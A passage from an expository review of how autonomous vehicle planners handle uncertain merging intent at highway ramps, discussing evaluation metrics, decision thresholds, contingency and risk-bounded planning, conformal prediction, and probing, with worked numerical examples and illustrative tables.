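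Simulated drivers can also distort the result. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced drivers who followed a simple formula with ones that had learned from real traffic. The driving score of a replayed human drive rose from 76 to 94, while that of a formula-based planner fell from 72 to 71. Surrounding vehicles that replay a recording don't react at all, and Yadav and Meisen warn that an ego vehicle can then wait for a merge gap that is guaranteed to appear. They still test on replayed traffic, because with reactive drivers they couldn't separate the ego vehicle's performance from the accuracy of the simulated traffic.

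A developer could test each forecaster with several kinds of simulated driver, including some who never yield, and trust only the differences between forecasters that persist across all of them. But reliably distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 independent drives per forecaster, far more than the 50 scenes in *Closing the Loop* or the 50 scenarios per experiment that Tran and colleagues used.

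### What a score for ramps would report

A useful score for ramps would report missed merges and false alarms separately, because if they are combined into a single number, an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. The table uses invented results to show what a report might contain.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Merges with no steady alarm 3 s before entry | 35% |
| Merges with no steady alarm 2 s before entry | 15% |
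| Merges with no steady alarm 1 s before entry | 4% |
| False alarms per hour near ramps | 0.5 |
| Merges among cars given a 10–20% chance | 22% |

The first three rows should cover only merges that matter to the ego vehicle. One test is whether the ego vehicle would need to brake at more than 2 m/s² when the car enters. This can be calculated as in the missed-merge example, without a planner. Entry also needs a fixed definition, such as the moment the car's side crosses the lane line.

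False alarms per hour are easier to interpret than a percentage. A forecaster that updates ten times a second makes 36,000 forecasts an hour for each car it follows. If 0.1% of them wrongly predict a merge, that is 36 wrong forecasts an hour. Several in a row may be a single alarm, so the report should count separate episodes, and only those long enough to make a car brake. It should also use the same alarm threshold for false alarms and missed merges. Otherwise a developer could use a sensitive setting to report few missed merges and a less sensitive one to report few false alarms.

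The last row measures calibration. In this example, the forecaster gave none of the cars more than a 20% chance of merging, but 22% of them merged, so its probabilities are too low. Measuring a merge rate near 10% to within two percentage points takes about 860 independent cases.

Researchers could calculate all of these from existing drone recordings by treating each highway vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. If the 69,172 vehicles in exiD were in view for 15 seconds each, they would provide almost 290 vehicle-hours, although many of those hours would show the same merges from different cars. The recordings can't show how a merging driver would have responded if the ego vehicle had braked or held its speed, so closed-loop tests would still be needed for that.

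## Can a planner stay safe when it is unsure of another driver's intent?

A planner can often stay safe by choosing actions that remain safe whichever way the other driver goes. How early it should act depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

### When to act

Suppose a missed merge costs *Cm*, a false merge alarm costs *Cf*, and a car has a probability *p* of merging. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *Cm*. If acting removes the danger, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cf*. The planner should therefore act when

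*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*).

If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Nearly every car in a lane that ends has more than a 2% chance of merging within a few seconds. If braking were a planner's only response, it would brake at every busy entrance, so it needs milder responses too. The table gives invented penalties for four of them.

| Response | Cost if the car merges | Cost if it stays | Cheapest when *p* is |
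|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 50 | 0 | Below 0.5% |
| Ease off | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5–10% |
| Open a gap | 3 | 1 | 10–67% |
| Brake | 1 | 5 | Above 67% |

If the planner could only hold its speed or brake, it would start braking at a probability of 9%. Easing off has so little downside that it is worth doing once the probability reaches 0.5%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a forecaster gives a car a 1% chance of merging and the true chance is 5%, a planner with a 2% threshold does nothing when it should act. Low probabilities are also hard to check, since measuring a 2% merge rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 independent cases. Even after recalibration, the filter by Kılınç and colleagues was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, more than the 2% threshold, although the error may be smaller for forecasts near zero.

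### Preparing for both intents

In *contingency planning*, the planner works out in advance what the ego vehicle will do in each case. *CoPlanner* (2025) splits the plan at a *branching time*. Until then the ego vehicle follows one path whatever the other driver does, and afterwards it has a separate path for each possibility. The procedure is roughly this:

1. List the other driver's possible intents and predict a path for each.
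2. Choose a branching time by which the intent should be clear.
3. Search for a shared first stretch and a continuation for each intent that avoid a collision in every case.
4. Pick the cheapest such plan, weighting each continuation by the probability of its intent.
5. Carry out the first action, measure again and repeat.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car on the acceleration lane is 20 m ahead at 22 m/s. After one second, the car will either enter the ego vehicle's lane or clearly stay out of it. If it merges, the ego vehicle must stay at least 5 m behind it. If it stays out, the ego vehicle accelerates back to 30 m/s at 1 m/s².

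| Action in the first second | Gap and closing speed afterwards | Braking needed if the car merges | Distance lost if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 12 m, 8 m/s | 4.6 m/s² | 0 m |
| Ease off at 2 m/s² | 13 m, 6 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | 3 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 14 m, 4 m/s | 0.9 m/s² | 10 m |

If the planner may brake at no more than 3 m/s² and it holds its speed, it has no acceptable response if the other car merges. Slowing slightly lets it respond safely whether the other car merges or stays in its lane, and delays it by a tenth of a second if the other car stays.

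At a ramp, a driver's intent may still be unclear after one second. In the congested merges that Wang and colleagues recorded, some cars drove along the lane line before changing lanes. If the planner treated this as a decision to stay in lane and accelerated at 1 m/s² for a second, the gap would be 6.5 m and closing at 7 m/s. The ego vehicle would then have to brake at 3.8 m/s² just to avoid contact. If it eased off for another second instead, braking at 2.7 m/s² would still preserve the 5 m margin.

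In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a branching time fixed in advance can make a vehicle too cautious or too slow to react. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses several branching times instead. In a simulated highway overtaking manoeuvre, four other vehicles each had two possible intents, which made 16 combinations. A planner with one branching time failed to finish in the time allowed, while one with four overtook safely. But the planner with four had a median computing time of 2.14 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 54 m.

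The planner also needs a rule for when to drop a branch. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustrative probability at which the planner could treat an intent as settled. Under the assumptions above, 95% is too low to rule out a merge, because a car with a 95% chance of staying in its lane has a 5% chance of merging, more than twice the 2% threshold.

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) compared planners in 100 randomly generated merges. Considering several predictions made merging much safer, but the results depended heavily on how the planner chose which scenarios to prepare for.

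### Guarantees and their conditions

Contingency planning protects the ego vehicle only against the driver intents that the planner considers. The table compares it with three other methods, which developers can combine with it.

| Method | Guarantee | Condition | Example of failure at a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning | A safe continuation for each listed intent | The list is complete and the intent becomes clear in time | A merging car stalls at the lane line |
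| Risk-bounded planning | The probability of a near collision stays below a limit | The manoeuvre probabilities are right | The probabilities come from straight road |
| Worst-case reachable sets | No collision, whatever the other driver intends | Drivers stay within assumed limits | A driver merges across the solid line |
| Conformal prediction | The forecast area contains the vehicle at a stated rate | New cases resemble the calibration data | The ramp is unfamiliar |

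*Risk-bounded planning* looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies

P(near collision within the planning horizon) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is a limit the developer chooses. Suppose a car has a 3% chance of changing lanes, and passing it would lead to a near collision in 20% of those cases. The risk is 0.6%, so the planner may pass if the limit is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, built a planner designed to stay safe when it is unsure what other drivers will do. It learned the typical path of each manoeuvre, and the spread around that path, from human demonstrations. It then used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each car was making each manoeuvre. They ran 1,000 simulated trials per planner, in which the car being controlled had to get past slower cars that might change lanes.

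| Planner | Trials without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 26.7 s |
| Risk limit 0.1% | 100% | 24.7 s |
| Risk limit 1% | 99.8% | 23.2 s |
| Risky | 28.6% | 19.2 s |

Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% added about 1.5 seconds. A thousand trials without a collision can't confirm that the planner meets the 0.1% limit, because a true collision rate of up to 0.3% would be compatible with that result. The limit also applies to each plan separately, so if 1,000 merges each carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one near collision would be 63%.

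Huang and colleagues assumed perfect sensing, and their guarantee depends on accurate manoeuvre probabilities. Probabilities that are reliable on straight road can be far too low at a ramp. If the planner assumed a 3% chance of a lane change but the true chance were 24%, the plan's real risk would be 4.8% instead of 0.6%, and the planner would not detect that it had exceeded its limit.

Worst-case planning accounts for anything another driver could do within assumed limits, so it doesn't need intent probabilities. All the positions the other vehicle could occupy at a given moment form its *reachable set*. The ego vehicle is safe if its path avoids all these sets and always leaves it a safe way to stop.

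At a ramp, the set of positions each car could reach grows quickly. A car at 22 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere from 30 to 75 m ahead after three seconds. If its side is 0.93 m from the lane line and it can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it could reach the line in just under a second. The planner therefore has to allow for each car on the acceleration lane merging almost immediately. When the ego vehicle is merging, the planner has to assume that the lag driver might close the gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses similar worst-case reasoning to set its minimum distances.

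Developers can shrink the sets by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues point out that such guarantees weaken when drivers break the rules, and that the ego vehicle's emergency manoeuvre might itself cause a collision. At a ramp, drivers who merge across the solid line would violate the assumption that drivers obey the rules.

### Widening the forecast

*Conformal prediction* uses a forecaster's past errors to decide how wide its forecasts should be. The developer runs the forecaster on recorded cases it was not trained on and ranks the errors by size. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the 901st smallest error becomes the radius of a circle around each new forecast. The circle will contain the vehicle's true position at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the forecaster is.

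That guarantee requires the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. The method can work well when this holds. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to its 95% target after calibration.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested what happens when new cases differ from those used for calibration. They used 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and a simple forecast that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading for six seconds. After calibration on vehicles driving straight, coverage for turning vehicles was only 66.9% instead of 90%. To restore 90% coverage, they had to widen the radius from about 20 m to 30–37 m, using methods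 that need an advance estimate of how much the new cases will differ.

Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore barely changed this simple forecast's errors, while a change of manoeuvre mattered much more. A developer who calibrates on straight road and then deploys at ramps changes the mix of manoeuvres. A learned forecaster may also rely on features of particular sites, so an unfamiliar ramp could affect it more than a new city affected the simple forecast. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the differences that can prevent developers from simply reusing old calibration data.

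The planner can also change the traffic on which its guarantee depends, a problem that *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) examines. For example, the ego vehicle may leave more room beside an entrance when forecasts are wider, and more drivers may then merge in front of it than did in the calibration data.

Even when the guarantee holds, it may not protect against merges. If 5% of cars merge, a forecast area that contains 95% of the lane keepers and none of the merging cars still covers 90% of all cars. Developers could calibrate separately for merges. They could also use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible manoeuvres, which a contingency planner could use as its branches.

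### Acting to learn the other driver's intent

The methods above respond to uncertainty, but a planner can also reduce it by making a small move and watching how the other driver reacts. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) model each surrounding driver as cautious or aggressive. When the ego vehicle gets close ahead of them in the next lane, a cautious driver slows to make room and an aggressive one speeds up to close the gap. Until then, both drive at their preferred speed, so the planner can't tell them apart by waiting.

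Suppose a planner initially assigns equal probability to a driver being cautious or aggressive. It predicts that a cautious driver will slow at 0.5 m/s² and an aggressive one will speed up at 0.5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in each case. If the driver then slows at 0.5 m/s², which is 7.4 times as likely from a cautious driver as from an aggressive one, the probability that the driver is cautious rises to 88%. But a driver who slows because of traffic ahead looks the same and may not intend to yield.

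*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulated ramp merge in which the ego vehicle accelerated briefly to test whether the other driver would yield, detected that they were yielding, and merged in front. Planners that didn't probe in this way merged behind. The system used its probing planner for only 8.6% of the process and a simpler one for the rest.

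In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues combined probing with plan-conditioned forecasts. When the forecast reactions to a path are widely spread, the estimated collision risk tends to rise, so the planner favours paths that are likely to produce a clear response. It does this without an explicit reward for learning about other drivers.

The planner had no collisions in 20 simulated on-ramp merges. In a second test, which required merging into an occupied adjacent lane, it succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% to 62.5% for the four alternatives. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs for this test too, but the percentages fit 16. If there were 16, the planner succeeded 12 times and the best alternative 10 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

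Speeds averaged only 2.5 m/s on the ramp and 3.4 m/s in the adjacent-lane test. A car travelling at 25 m/s that waited three seconds to see whether a driver was yielding would use more than a third of any entrance lane Li and colleagues mapped. A probe at that speed could also make the lag driver brake sharply, so the results don't yet show that probing is safe on a highway.

### Estimating how willing a driver is to cooperate

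A planner may need less probing if it can estimate a driver's willingness to yield from how they have been driving. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, calculate a cooperation score between 0 and 1 for the lag driver:

*c* = *α* × *c*(style) + (1 − *α*) × *c*(interaction).

The style score comes from the driver's speed, acceleration and classification as aggressive, normal or conservative. The interaction score comes from distances and relative speeds. For each situation, a network sets the style score's weight, *α*, and the interaction score gets the remaining 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.4, a style score of 0.3 and an interaction score of 0.8, the combined score is 0.6.

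The framework uses this score to decide whether to change lanes. On recordings from Interstate 80, it matched the human driver's choice 96.98% of the time, slightly better than a Transformer at 96.51%. Its accuracy fell to 82.28% when it was tested on the highD dataset without retraining. In simulation, it completed 86.83% of lane changes, compared with 78.12% for a rule-based method.

These results provide little evidence about whether the score measures cooperation. The accuracy figures are for predictions about the driver who may change lanes, not about whether the lag driver yields. The surrounding vehicles in the simulation replayed recordings, so they couldn't cooperate with the ego vehicle or refuse to. In a test of the framework's components, adding style labels lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.7% but raised the share of completed lane changes from 83.75% to 86.83%. Qiu and colleagues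 leave merging to future work.

### Messages between vehicles

Vehicles could also broadcast their planned maneuvers by radio, but the receiver has to work out which car sent each message. Liu and colleagues note that satellite positions are typically off by 1 to 5 m. They allow 3.5 seconds to match messages to the vehicles on radar, and a car moving at 25 m/s travels 88 m in that time.

In simulations of dangerous merges based on exiD, the average time gap was 0.60 seconds. An automated merging car using only its own sensors increased the gap to 1.77 seconds, and cooperation by radio increased it to 1.80 seconds. Most of the safety gain therefore came from better control of the merging car, while radio messages mainly made its movements smoother. Cars without radios can't send these messages, but roadside equipment could detect the cars and broadcast their positions.

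### Can too much caution cause crashes?

The main objection to this caution is that it could replace one danger with another. An ego vehicle that slows for every possible merge holds up traffic and may be hit from behind. One that waits for a perfect gap may get stuck at the end of the acceleration lane.

The risk from behind depends mostly on how hard the ego vehicle brakes. Easing off, as in the contingency example, shortens the gap to a normally attentive follower by only 3 m. If a truck close behind makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, the decision rule's threshold for acting rises from 2% to 17%. That is a reason to ease off early, because waiting until a merge is likely could leave hard braking as the only option.

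The objection is stronger against planners that ignore how other drivers react, because they are prone to the frozen robot problem described earlier. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, Mustafa and colleagues' probing planner got stuck in 5% of runs, compared with 10% to 30% for the four planners they tested it against. Their on-ramp test showed that extra caution doesn't always prevent crashes. But neither they nor Huang and colleagues report how much the traffic behind had to slow, so these tests don't show whether the planners shifted risk to other drivers.

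The most serious problem for a merging ego vehicle is being stranded at the end of the lane without a suitable gap. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) assumes that a vehicle in this position will change lanes anyway, and acknowledges that this raises significant safety concerns. If highway traffic is moving at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², the lag vehicle gains 6 m on it before it reaches traffic speed after a merge at 25 m/s, 25 m after a merge at 20 m/s, and 225 m after a merge from a standstill.

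Slowing down on the acceleration lane can make the merge more dangerous, and the planner has to account for the lane running out while it waits. On a 200 m lane, an ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s needs 78 m to stop at 4 m/s². That leaves 122 m, or just under five seconds, to find a gap before it must brake to stop within the lane. A contingency planner can use this time to keep two options open, merging ahead of the lag vehicle or matching its speed and merging behind it, and should stop only as a last resort.
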